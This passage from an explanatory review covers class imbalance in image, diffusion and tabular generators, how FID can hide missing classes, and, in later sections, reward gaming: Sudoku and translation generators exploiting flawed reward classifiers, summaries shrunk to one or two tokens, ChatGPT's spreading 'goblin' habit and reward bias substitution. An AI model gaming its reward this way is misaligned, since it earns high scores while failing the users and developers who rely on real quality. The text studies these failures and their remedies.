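NoisyTwins is a 2023 method by Rangwani and others that separates the classes in the generator's latent space and encourages variety within each class. UTLO improved only slightly on it. For each method, the UTLO team trained two models and reported the best version by few-shot FID, so small differences may not mean much.

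UTLO needs a label for every training photo and common classes that resemble the rare ones at low resolution, so it may help little with a rare animal that has an unusual body shape. Sharing too much between classes can also reduce image quality. For the 64 × 64 animal faces, withholding the label up to 32 × 32 pixels instead of 8 × 8 raised the FID from 26.2 to 38.0, because too few layers were left to learn what distinguishes the classes.

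*Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) combines generation with and without class labels in diffusion models, which don't need a discriminator.

### Retraining a face GAN on its own images

A developer may have a biased GAN but no access to the photos it was trained on. In *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023) used the GAN itself to produce a balanced training set. (This is not the Jain who ran the faculty study.) The researchers started with StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. Of 10,000 faces it generated, more than 5,000 were white and fewer than 500 were Black or Indian.

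For each of six racial groups, the method draws random latent vectors until a pre-trained classifier assigns the resulting face to that group. It then makes small random changes to the vector, keeping those that move it further from the starting point without changing the group the classifier assigns. Repeating this produces many different faces. The team generated 50,000 synthetic identities, varied their pose, expression and lighting to make 13.5 million images, and trained a new StyleGAN2 on them. They also added a penalty whenever any group made up less than a sixth of a generated batch.

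They measured imbalance as the Euclidean distance between the six groups' shares and equal shares, where zero means a perfectly even split.

| Training | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|
| FFHQ | 0.453 |
| FFHQ with reweighting | 0.459 |
| FFHQ with the group penalty | 0.450 |
| Balanced generated faces | 0.099 |
| Balanced generated faces with the group penalty | 0.095 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the generated faces. The penalty probably did little because, as the paper describes the algorithm, it assigns each face entirely to the group that the classifier rates as most likely. A small change to a face usually doesn't change its group, so the penalty gives the generator almost no gradient.

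The failure of reweighting is more surprising, since under the ideal calculation it should produce equal shares. The weights may have applied to generated faces as well as real ones. They would then cancel out, as they do in RareGAN, and leave the target shares unchanged.

The approach depends heavily on the classifier used to identify Black or Indian faces for the training set. If the same classifier also measures the final shares, its mistakes won't show up in the results. The original GAN must also be able to produce some faces from each group, because the search needs them as a starting point. Even then, the new GAN learns only from generated faces, so it gets no new information about real people.

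### How FID can hide a missing class

FID can give a good score to a generator that has lost a rare class. It summarises each set of images by the average and spread of features extracted by a neural network, then compares the two summaries. Suppose that a generator draws both dogs and otters perfectly but makes a share v of otters instead of the real share w. The part of FID that compares the averages is then

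(w − v)² × d²,

where d is the distance between the average dog and the average otter. If otters make up 1% of the photos and the generator never draws them, this comes to only 0.0001 d². If a developer deliberately rebalances a 95/5 collection to 50/50 and then compares the output with the original photos, it is about 0.2 d², or roughly 2,000 times as much. The part of FID that compares the spread generally points the same way. FID can therefore penalise a developer for correcting an imbalance much more than for dropping a rare class.

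The UTLO paper warns that overall FID can be better even when results on the rare classes are not. On AnimalFaces, the unconditional GAN had a better overall FID than the conditional one (39.4 compared with 51.4) but a worse FID on the rare classes (104.1 compared with 87.1). On CIFAR-10, gSR improved the overall FID but not the rare-class FID. The paper recommends comparing generated images with a balanced set of real ones where such a set exists, and scoring the rare classes separately with an equal number of real images from each.

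Jain and colleagues compared sets of real photos and found that the mix of racial groups strongly affects FID. The FID between two separate sets of white faces from FFHQ was 1.76, while FIDs between sets from different racial groups ranged from 12 to 60. Their rebalanced face GAN had an FID of 27.2 against FFHQ, compared with 4.6 for the original GAN, but this difference doesn't show that the rebalanced GAN's faces look worse.

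However, the faces may have become less varied. Recall fell from 0.43 to 0.10, although this was also measured against the unbalanced FFHQ photos. The team's CIFAR-10 experiment is easier to interpret because it used a balanced set of real images. The same method lowered the FID from 11.1 to 6.3 in that experiment, but recall fell from 0.44 to 0.39. A GAN trained on the full balanced dataset had a recall of 0.57. Retraining on generated images therefore corrected the class shares but didn't restore the missing variety.

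Measuring FID separately for each class removes the effect of class proportions, but the scores can still be misleading. Rangwani found that within-class FID computed with features from Inception, the usual network, was better for a GAN that had collapsed on its rare classes than for NoisyTwins, which generated more varied images of those classes. The ranking was correct when FID was computed with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

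### Imbalances that the labels miss

Balancing the classes does not correct imbalance within a class. Suppose that 90% of the otter photos show otters in water. Oversampling otters multiplies the photos in water and on land by the same factor, so an ideal classifier still gives a typical otter in water log-odds 2.20 higher than an equally typical one on land, provided both are equally common among the negatives. Class Balancing GAN doesn't correct this imbalance either, because its classifier labels all of these photos as otters.

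Correcting the balance of one attribute can also change the balance of another. For example, if 5% of the faces in a collection belong to a minority group, and men make up 80% of that group and half of everyone else, then men make up 51.5% of the whole collection. Oversampling the minority group until it makes up half of the training data raises the share of men to 65%.

Developers could avoid this by balancing every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and many would have few photos or none. Self-Diagnosing GAN can in principle detect a neglected combination without a label for it, but it can't supply examples that the collection lacks.

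## Generators trained without a discriminator

If a GAN trained on few otter photos produces poor otter images, the cause could be the discriminator's scores or the shortage of photos. Comparing GANs with generators trained without a discriminator or any other learned reward helps separate these explanations. If those generators fail on rare classes in the same way, the failure doesn't require a learned reward. The comparison is rough because they also differ from GANs in architecture and training time.

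### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion models are the main alternative to GANs for images. During training, the program takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and (typically) 1,000, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where only noise remains. A network receives x_t and t, often with a class label, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over images, steps and noise samples. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

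Every training image counts equally in this average, so a class's weight in the loss is its share of the images. *CORAL* (2025) reports that CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, has 10,847 photos in 100 classes. The largest class has 500 photos and the smallest has five, or 0.046% of the total. If the network's errors on the smallest class doubled, the overall loss would rise by about 0.05%.

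The diffusion loss is closely related to maximum likelihood, so it penalizes a network heavily for dropping a class completely but only slightly for rendering it badly. A network can also overfit, because it achieves the lowest possible loss on a finite training set by only reproducing the training images, and the smallest class has five.

### Poor quality and near-copies

In *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023), Qin, Zheng and colleagues trained DDPM, a standard diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on long-tailed versions of both, in which the largest class has 100 times as many photos as the smallest. They also tested their own remedy, CBDM, and compared all the output with balanced sets of real photos.

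| Training data | Photos | DDPM: FID | DDPM: recall | CBDM: FID | CBDM: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.16 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 12,406 | 5.76 | 0.57 | 5.46 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 3.11 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10,847 | 7.38 | 0.52 | 6.26 | 0.57 |

The long-tailed sets are also much smaller, so the table alone can't show that imbalance caused the decline. But Qin and colleagues also plotted FID for each class, and it rose steeply as classes became rarer. Images of the common classes still looked good, while many images of the rarest classes were unrecognisable. For one class with about six training photos, DDPM produced images very similar to those photos.

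*Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* reports the same problem in newer models and at higher resolution. For example, the "red wine" class in a long-tailed version of ImageNet has 13 photos, and a standard diffusion transformer still produced inferior images of it after 900,000 training steps.

Oversampling rare classes also worsened DDPM. On CIFAR-100-LT, sampling classes in proportion to the square root of their shares raised its FID from 7.38 to 9.72, and sampling all classes equally raised it to 10.50. Discriminator overfitting may explain the similar result for BigGAN, but DDPM has no discriminator, so repeating training images can evidently harm a generator without one.

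CBDM adds a second term to the loss. For each noisy image, the network predicts the noise once with the correct label and once with a randomly drawn label, and the second term penalises the difference between the two predictions. The penalty grows with the timestep t, so it is strongest when the image is mostly noise and classes are hard to tell apart. This lets the network apply what it has learned from common classes to rare ones, much as UTLO does in GANs.

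Qin and colleagues derive CBDM's penalty as a correction for unequal class frequencies. That explanation is doubtful because an ideal model given the label learns what each class looks like, which doesn't depend on how common the class is. CBDM also lowered the FID by 13% on balanced CIFAR-100, nearly as much as the 15% on the long-tailed version. Sharing features between classes therefore seems a better explanation than correcting for their frequencies.

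Another result points to scarce data as a cause. ADA, the image augmentations from StyleGAN2-ADA, lowered DDPM's FID on CIFAR-100-LT to 6.16 without any class balancing. That is slightly better than CBDM alone, and combining ADA with CBDM gave 5.81. DiffAug, a different set of augmentations, raised DDPM's FID to 9.19, so the choice of augmentations matters.

### Class shares without a discriminator

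Class-conditional diffusion models generate whichever class the user requests, so researchers have to train a diffusion model without labels and count the classes it produces to find out whether it copies or amplifies the class shares in its training data.

Perera and Patel trained a diffusion model on 28,760 FairFace photos, 57.5% of white people and 42.5% of Black people, and generated the same number of faces. A race classifier labelled 66% of the generated faces white and 34% Black. The classifier was 97% accurate on real faces, so labelling errors are unlikely to account for the whole change. The majority gender's share also grew slightly, from 51.4% to 54% for men in the FairFace model and from 55.3% to 58% for women in a separate model trained on FFHQ.

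A generator without a discriminator amplified an imbalance, whereas StyleGAN2-ADA reproduced an 80/20 split of faces from the same collection to within a few percentage points. This comparison includes only one diffusion model per dataset, and the same study found that gender shares can drift even when the training photos are evenly split. Diffusion models trained on balanced sets of 300 or 10,000 FFHQ photos generated too many women, while those trained on 1,000 generated too many men.

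Song, Gim and Choi (2025), in *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation*, studied flow matching, a method related closely to diffusion, in which a network learns the path from noise to an image. They trained models without labels on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, again with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, and used a separate classifier to sort the generated images into classes. For each class, they divided the error in its share of the images by its true share, then averaged the results across classes.

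| Method | CIFAR-10-LT: average share error | CIFAR-100-LT: average share error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flow matching | 0.84 | 2.41 |
| With optimal-transport pairing | 1.02 | 2.79 |
| Song and colleagues' reweighting | 0.40 | 1.82 |

These errors are large, but they don't show that the rare classes were underrepresented. A class that disappears has an error of only 1, so an average of 2.41 means that some classes appeared at several times their true share. The classifier may have caused much of this excess. If it mistakenly put just 0.2% of the other images into CIFAR-100-LT's smallest class, that class would seem more than five times as common as it should be.

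The likelihood scores are more useful because they measure, without a classifier, how well a model fits real photos of each class. Song and colleagues' method improved these scores for every class of CIFAR-10-LT by about 3% to 5%, with larger gains for the rare classes.

The method gives each photo a "majority score" that is high in dense regions of the data and low in sparse ones, then divides the photo's loss by that score raised to a power k. In theory, k = 1 reproduces the data's distribution and larger values over-represent unusual photos, but k = 10 gave the best FID, even against a test set with the same long tail as the training data. This suggests that ordinary training models rare photos less well than the theory predicts. The method lowered the FID on CIFAR-100-LT from 25.6 to 15.4, and from 31.9 to 18.4 when the imbalance was 1,000 to 1.

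### Financial records

*Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares four kinds of generator trained on the same six datasets of financial tables. CTGAN is a GAN and the only one of the four with a discriminator. TabDiff is a diffusion model. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it. The Gaussian copula is a classical statistical model that fits the columns and their correlations directly.

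Each dataset has a rare label, such as defaulting on a loan. The table gives the percentage of records with that label, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Real data | Copula | TabDiff | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 23.9 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Bank customers leaving | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 30.5 | 13.4 |
| Bank marketing | 11.6 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
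| Credit card default | 22.1 | 21.9 | 20.3 | 32.1 | 14.6 |
| German credit | 30.0 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 12.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 33.0 | 1.9 |

The GAN produced too many rare records in all six datasets, while TabDiff and TVAE produced too few in five. TabDiff's shortfalls were small, at most a tenth of the true share, but TVAE lost more than half of the rare records in German credit and nearly three-quarters in Give Me Some Credit.

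Zuo and colleagues attribute CTGAN's surplus of rare records to its training method, which deliberately selects records with uncommon values more often, so the surplus doesn't show that discriminators protect rare classes. As part of a redesign for privacy, they also built a version that samples records at their natural rates. Without any privacy noise, this version produced 11.9% rare records on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 33.0% for the original CTGAN, and 20.1% compared with 30.5% on data about customers leaving a bank. These results fit the sampling explanation, although the redesign also changed other components.

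A class can disappear almost completely from a generator's output even without a discriminator. The most extreme losses came from a private version of TVAE, whose training limits each record's influence and adds noise. In five of the six datasets, the rare label made up between 0% and 3.1% of its output at every noise level. A private CTGAN with the same privacy settings kept at least three-fifths of the true share in those five datasets.

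Zuo and colleagues then discarded records with the more common label until both labels were equally frequent, and retrained the generators. The smaller class made up 49% to 50% of the copula's output, 43% to 49% of TabDiff's, 36% to 50% of CTGAN's and 44% to 50% of TVAE's. The reported figure is below 50% in all 72 conditions, including the private versions, probably because the study reports whichever label came out less often. We therefore can't tell whether the generators still produced the formerly rare label less often.

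To test how useful the generated records were, the team trained a classifier on them and tested it on real ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, where guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the six datasets, calculated from the reported scores:

| Generator | Trained on full data | Trained on balanced data | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
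| Copula | 0.52 | 0.69 | 6 of 6 |
| TabDiff | 0.63 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |
| CTGAN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 5 of 6 |
| TVAE | 0.65 | 0.71 | 6 of 6 |

Balancing the classes helped generators with and without a discriminator, even though it left them with fewer records. For these datasets, class imbalance seems to matter more than a scarcity of rare-class records. Give Me Some Credit, for example, has about 10,000 records with the rare label. In long-tailed photo collections, scarcity matters more.

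However, each balanced condition used a single training run. TabDiff's score on the bank customer churn dataset fell from 0.71 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and one failed run could explain the drop. Without this dataset, TabDiff's average would have risen from 0.62 to 0.71. In the control, a classifier trained on balanced real records from Give Me Some Credit scored only 0.59, while classifiers trained on balanced synthetic records scored 0.75 or more. Something other than the quality of the synthetic data may have affected these scores.

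### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Developers can add a learned reward to a diffusion model after training. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier g estimates the probability that a noisy image belongs to the requested class y, and its gradient adjusts each noise prediction. *Mediffusion* (2024), which applies the method to medical images, gives the rule, here in simplified notation:

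adjusted noise = predicted noise − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇ log g(y|x_t).

The gradient ∇ log g(y|x) points toward changes to the image that raise the classifier's probability for class y. Developers often multiply this gradient by a strength s. The samples then come from roughly the diffusion model's own distribution multiplied by g(y|x)^s, so log g works like a frozen reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/s.

An ideal classifier trained on 95% dogs and 5% otters would not push requested otters toward dogs at a guidance scale of s = 1. Consider two images that are equally typical of otters: a clear otter and a borderline image that is just as typical of dogs. A diffusion model trained on the same photos generates the borderline image 20 times as often, because dogs are so common. The classifier gives that image only a 5% chance of being an otter, which reduces its frequency by a factor of 20. The two effects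 cancel, so the output matches the real otters.

Balancing only the classifier would give the borderline image a 50% chance of being an otter, so dog-like images would be ten times too common among the requested otters. The classifier needs the same class proportions as the diffusion model it guides.

Stronger guidance harms the rare class more, by reducing its variety. At s = 3, the borderline image's frequency falls by an additional factor of 400 when the user requests an otter, but by only about 10% when the user requests a dog. The generated otters then lack dog-like features, including ones that many real otters have.

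Real classifiers are less accurate on rare classes. In *Balancing Act* (2024), a classifier trained on 10,000 white and 1,000 Black faces performed poorly on Black faces and improved after the researchers added 9,000 generated ones. If a guiding classifier has learned little about otters, its gradient may be too weak to overcome the diffusion model's tendency to produce dogs, and the output could again favor the majority class. However, *Balancing Act* didn't use its classifier for guidance, and there seems to be no published test of guidance with a classifier trained on imbalanced data.

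The closest evidence comes from methods that use guidance to generate rare images. *Don't Play Favorites* (2023) trains a classifier to recognise how unusual an image's features are and steers generation toward the unusual ones. It reports that performance depends on how many samples were used to build the classifier. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that reverses the usual gradient to generate atypical members of a class. A classifier's gradient can therefore steer a model toward rare features as well as away from them.

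Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance instead, which *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) describes as another way to model the same gradient. The network predicts the noise with and without the label, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which amounts to using an implicit classifier inside the generator. Qin and colleagues used this method for their main results, so their DDPM is not a pure example of generation without a learned score. At high guidance strength, its images of one medium-sized class almost exactly matched a training photo.

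### Symptoms that need a learned reward

Generators trained without a discriminator can also produce rare-class images that are poor in quality, low in variety or nearly copied from the training set. They can amplify class shares too, and the private TVAE lost a class almost completely. Finding any of these problems in a GAN is therefore weak evidence that its discriminator favours the majority.

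Other failures have appeared only with a learned reward. In ACGAN, the goal of making images look real conflicts with the goal of matching the requested class. A GAN can also jump from one cluster of data to the next as its discriminator learns to detect the generated samples in each. Diffusion training has a fixed target for every noisy image, so the generator does not optimize a changing score.

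None of these studies trained the same network on the same data with and without a discriminator, so their results don't show how much of a GAN's under-generation comes from its reward.

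## Sudoku with a flawed reward classifier: when a rare feature wins

A short program can check whether a Sudoku grid is valid. This makes it easier to show that a learned reward caused a failure than it is with photographs, for which nobody knows the correct scores. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) used this to train generators against classifiers with known faults. In its clearest experiment, the classifier learned from equal numbers of positive and negative examples, yet a feature found in only one example in 2,000 came to dominate the generator's output.

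A valid grid has nine rows of nine digits, with no digit repeated in any row, column or 3 × 3 box. Each grid was written row by row as a string of 81 digits. A text generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to write the rest. It first learned to imitate example grids (by maximum likelihood), then trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen classifier. The reward was the classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid, and a KL penalty applied throughout.

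### Five hundred wrong labels

The classifier was trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The researchers meant this to imitate a systematic human error, such as annotators mislabelling texts on an obscure topic.

The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that the team sampled. It rejected another 1,000 grids that ended in 7 but had too few digits, so it had learned a slightly more specific rule than "grids ending in 7 are valid".

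Held-out accuracy could not have revealed the fault. The test set of 50,000 examples had the same labelling errors, so it probably contained about 25 invalid grids ending in 7, all labelled valid. Accepting them therefore counted as correct. Even with correct labels, accepting these grids would have lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

A generator trained only by imitation completed 74.7% of the grids correctly, despite the 500 bad examples. With reinforcement learning, about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference grids. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the outputs were valid.

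Correct grids presumably scored well too, but the generator probably abandoned them because ending in 7 was an easy way to raise the reward for grids it couldn't solve. Solving a grid can require getting 45 digits right, while ending in 7 requires only one. Once most outputs end in 7, the reward hardly depends on the other digits, so training does little to keep them correct.

### When the misleading feature is common

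In another experiment, the classifier trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The last row of a valid grid never repeats a digit, while 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeat there. A classifier could therefore do very well by checking only that row. This one reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out examples.

Pang and colleagues sorted the generator's outputs from the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning:

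| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Of the outputs without a repeat in the last row, 92.8% were wrong, and these received almost as much reward as correct ones. This is good evidence that the classifier was a poor reward, but weaker evidence that training amplified the feature. The generator started by imitating valid grids, which never have a repeat in that row, so most of its outputs may have lacked one from the start.

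The 0.670 is also surprisingly high for grids that break the rule the classifier supposedly learned. The generator's outputs begin with at least 36 correct digits, so they look much more like valid grids than random invalid ones do. The classifier had probably never had to reject a nearly valid grid.

### Safe words in translation

The same thing happened in machine translation without any planted errors. Expert annotators had marked up to five serious errors in each translation in a large Chinese-to-English dataset. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether each word was free of errors, then used its scores as the reward for a translation model.

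The annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three-quarters. Translation quality fell from 23.1 to at best 21.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

In another run, the generator favoured "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the annotated data but was error-free about 95% of the time. It began to write that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus. A further run produced "in accordance with" too often. Since the favoured wording changed from run to run, the data alone didn't determine which low-error word the generator would overuse.

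The reward may have contributed because it is the sum of the generator's word scores, so adding a safe word raises it whether or not the translation needs that word.

### Gaps in the training data

Reinforcement learning can also favor a feature that never appears in the classifier's training data. In a third Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in 2 to 9. After reinforcement learning, the reward again exceeded 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the completions were valid. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift.

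Pang and colleagues found two examples in real tasks. In one, they rewarded a summariser when a classifier rated its summaries as faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens (words or parts of words), but the summariser learned to write summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Summaries this short are useless, but they are hard to call unfaithful.

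The other example used BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, as the reward. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, meaning more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeated. On long passages, BLEURT gave such translations an average score of 42.7, slightly more than the 42.3 it gave to translations with little repetition. The generator's long translations became more repetitive as training went on.

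### Frequent features and predictive features

These results separate how common a feature is from how reliably it goes with a positive label. A feature's frequency among the positives matters only in comparison with its frequency among the negatives. If an ideal classifier can see only one feature, that feature shifts the log-odds by the log of the ratio between these two frequencies. The last two rows of this table are invented for comparison.

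| Feature | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid ends in 7 | 0.1% | 0% | no upper limit |
| No repeat in last nine digits | 100% | 0.1% | +6.9 |
| A rare phrase | 0.1% | 0.01% | +2.3 |
| A common style | 90% | 80% | +0.1 |

Among the positive examples, the common style appears 900 times as often as the rare phrase, but the phrase is much stronger evidence for a high reward.

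Majority-class features score highest when the majority class is more common among the positives than among the negatives, as with the dogs in the opening example. In preference data, the majority style scores highest if people choose it more often. The majority class can also benefit when the classifier has too few minority examples to learn from. Five hundred examples were enough for the classifier to learn a single digit in a fixed position, but a subtle feature would presumably need more.

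If the negatives contain the same mix of classes as the positives, the class shares cancel and the majority has no advantage in the ideal case. A rare feature with unusually clean labels can then score higher than every common one. StyleGAN3's discriminator also gave high scores to bright, pink-haired faces, which were uncommon, but the cause is unknown.

Oversampling would not have helped with the Sudoku grids. Every grid that ends in 7 is labelled valid, so showing those grids to the classifier ten times as often would train it further to accept them.

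### Goblins in ChatGPT

The Sudoku generator had only 43,000 parameters, and the researchers claimed to show only that such failures can happen. A similar failure later appeared in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use grew further with later models.

The company traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Engineers then compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the versions with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

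The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI suggests that some of the model's own outputs became examples for later imitation training, which could teach the habit again. Removing the reward therefore wasn't enough, so OpenAI also filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it needed an explicit instruction not to mention goblins.

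This is a company's account of its own product, and it omits the size of the reward difference and whether the reward came from a learned classifier. But it fits the pattern in which a rare feature that is associated with high reward becomes common.

### A stronger KL penalty

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, and the Sudoku runs already had one, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. But Pang and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the failure, so they chose the β that gave the highest learned reward. Their result therefore doesn't show how well a carefully chosen penalty would work.

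In theory, the KL penalty should have helped a lot. At the optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If the imitation-trained generator solved 74.7% of grids and ended about 0.1% in 7, like its training data, correct grids should still outnumber false grids ending in 7 by roughly 750 to 1. For 85% of the optimal output to end in 7, those grids would have to score higher than correct ones by about 0.08 at β = 0.01, which is plausible, or by 0.8 at β = 0.1, which is not. The other possibility is that the generator never came close to the optimum, because learning to write a 7 was much easier than learning to solve more grids.

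A stronger penalty holds the generator closer to the imitation-trained model, which may be poor, especially where good examples are scarce. Choosing β requires a separate measure of quality, since the learned reward is in doubt. In the BLEURT experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a large β.

The researchers also suggest adding a discriminator that uses reference texts as its real examples. This should work well against the 7s. If 7s end 85% of outputs and 0.1% of reference texts, an ideal discriminator lowers their log-odds by 6.7. The researchers did not try this, and they warn that GANs are hard to train on text.

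### Asking people again

Pang and colleagues had more confidence in repeated annotation, in which people label the generator's latest outputs and developers retrain the reward on them. Suppose annotators correctly labelled 1,000 new Sudoku outputs, and 850 of them were invalid grids ending in 7. Adding those 850 to the original 500 would cut the share of such grids labelled valid from 100% to 37%. A thousand labels could therefore do a lot to correct a classifier trained on a million examples, because the generator concentrates its outputs where the classifier is wrong.

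Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on a small language model. A much larger reward model replaced the human annotators and measured true quality. In the first round, quality collapsed once the language model moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round the quality score stayed positive at the same distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward remained.

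Pooling the labels from every round worked best, partly because it provided more data. But using only the newest labels, with the amount of data held constant, also improved greatly on the first round, so labelling recent outputs must help even without adding data. Restarting the generator from the original model each round was also safest. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier damage, even with a better reward.

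The simulated annotator in this study was always right by definition. Human annotators who believe that grids ending in 7 are valid would give the same wrong answer in every round. Repeated annotation can fill gaps in the data and break accidental correlations, but it can't correct a mistake that the annotators keep making.

### Repairing the reward model

New labels are expensive, so researchers have recently looked for cheaper ways to find a reward model's errors. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used the reward model to search for its own mistakes. To find bad answers with high scores, they trained a language model on reversed preferences so that it tended to write bad answers, then picked words that raised the reward. They did the opposite to find good answers with low scores. They then added corrected examples based on 5% of the training pairs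 and retrained the reward model.

On average, the new reward models were less easily misled by padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters, although they did slightly worse on capitals. Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Researchers can use the method without knowing in advance what the misleading feature is, but it can't find every error or explain the ones it finds.

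Other methods start from named features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) suppresses neurons that respond to a known bias such as length, changing less than 2% of the neurons. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to and edits only its final layer, with average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies candidate biases itself, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, and retrains the reward model to resist them.

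Such errors also occur in recent, strong models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines persistent biases in five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. The reward model's design also matters. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared reward models that have a separate scoring layer with ones that compute the reward from a language model's own word probabilities. With the same training data, the second kind relied more on particular words, which is the sort of error behind "conduct".

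Removing one bias from a reward model may lead the generator to exploit another. After the translation experiments, Pang and colleagues suspected that if they banned the favoured words, the generator would find others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed something similar when they added a length penalty to a modern reward model. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the generator's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the length penalty, the same training caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. It is less certain that accuracy fell because the generator was optimising for confidence, since shorter answers could be less accurate for other reasons.

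They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because the outcome depends on the generator that trains against the reward. They surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none came with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend training at least two different generators against the repaired reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness, though this covers only the features that developers think to measure.

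## Video models tuned on human image preferences

Developers often tune video generators with reward models fitted to people's choices between still images. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured gender and ethnicity in the preference data, the reward models and the tuned videos. They concluded that tuning passes on the biases in human preferences and frequently amplifies them. For gender, the results with one reward model fit this conclusion, but two others made the video model's gender split much more even. For ethnicity, the measurements from the three stages hardly match.

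### Counting who appears

The team's test, VideoBiasEval, uses 42 verbs such as "bake", "fish" and "read", each in a fixed scene. One set of prompts describes the subject only as "a person", and a second set names one of seven ethnic groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. The team generated ten videos per prompt and sampled 16 frames from each. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in every frame, and the team used majority votes to reduce these to one label per video.

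Three people checked 400 of the videos. Their majority vote matched the automatic gender label for 99% of videos and the automatic ethnicity label for 83.3%, so the gender results are more reliable.

The gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. A score of 0.8 means 90% of the people are men. The ethnicity score is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups were equally common. Cai and colleagues use an even split as a reference point and don't claim that it matches any real population.

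### The preference datasets

HPDv2 contains 798,000 choices among 434,000 images, according to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). Pick-a-Pic comes from a web app whose users typed a prompt and picked the better of two images. Cai and colleagues kept only the comparisons that showed a person doing one of the verbs in their study: 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

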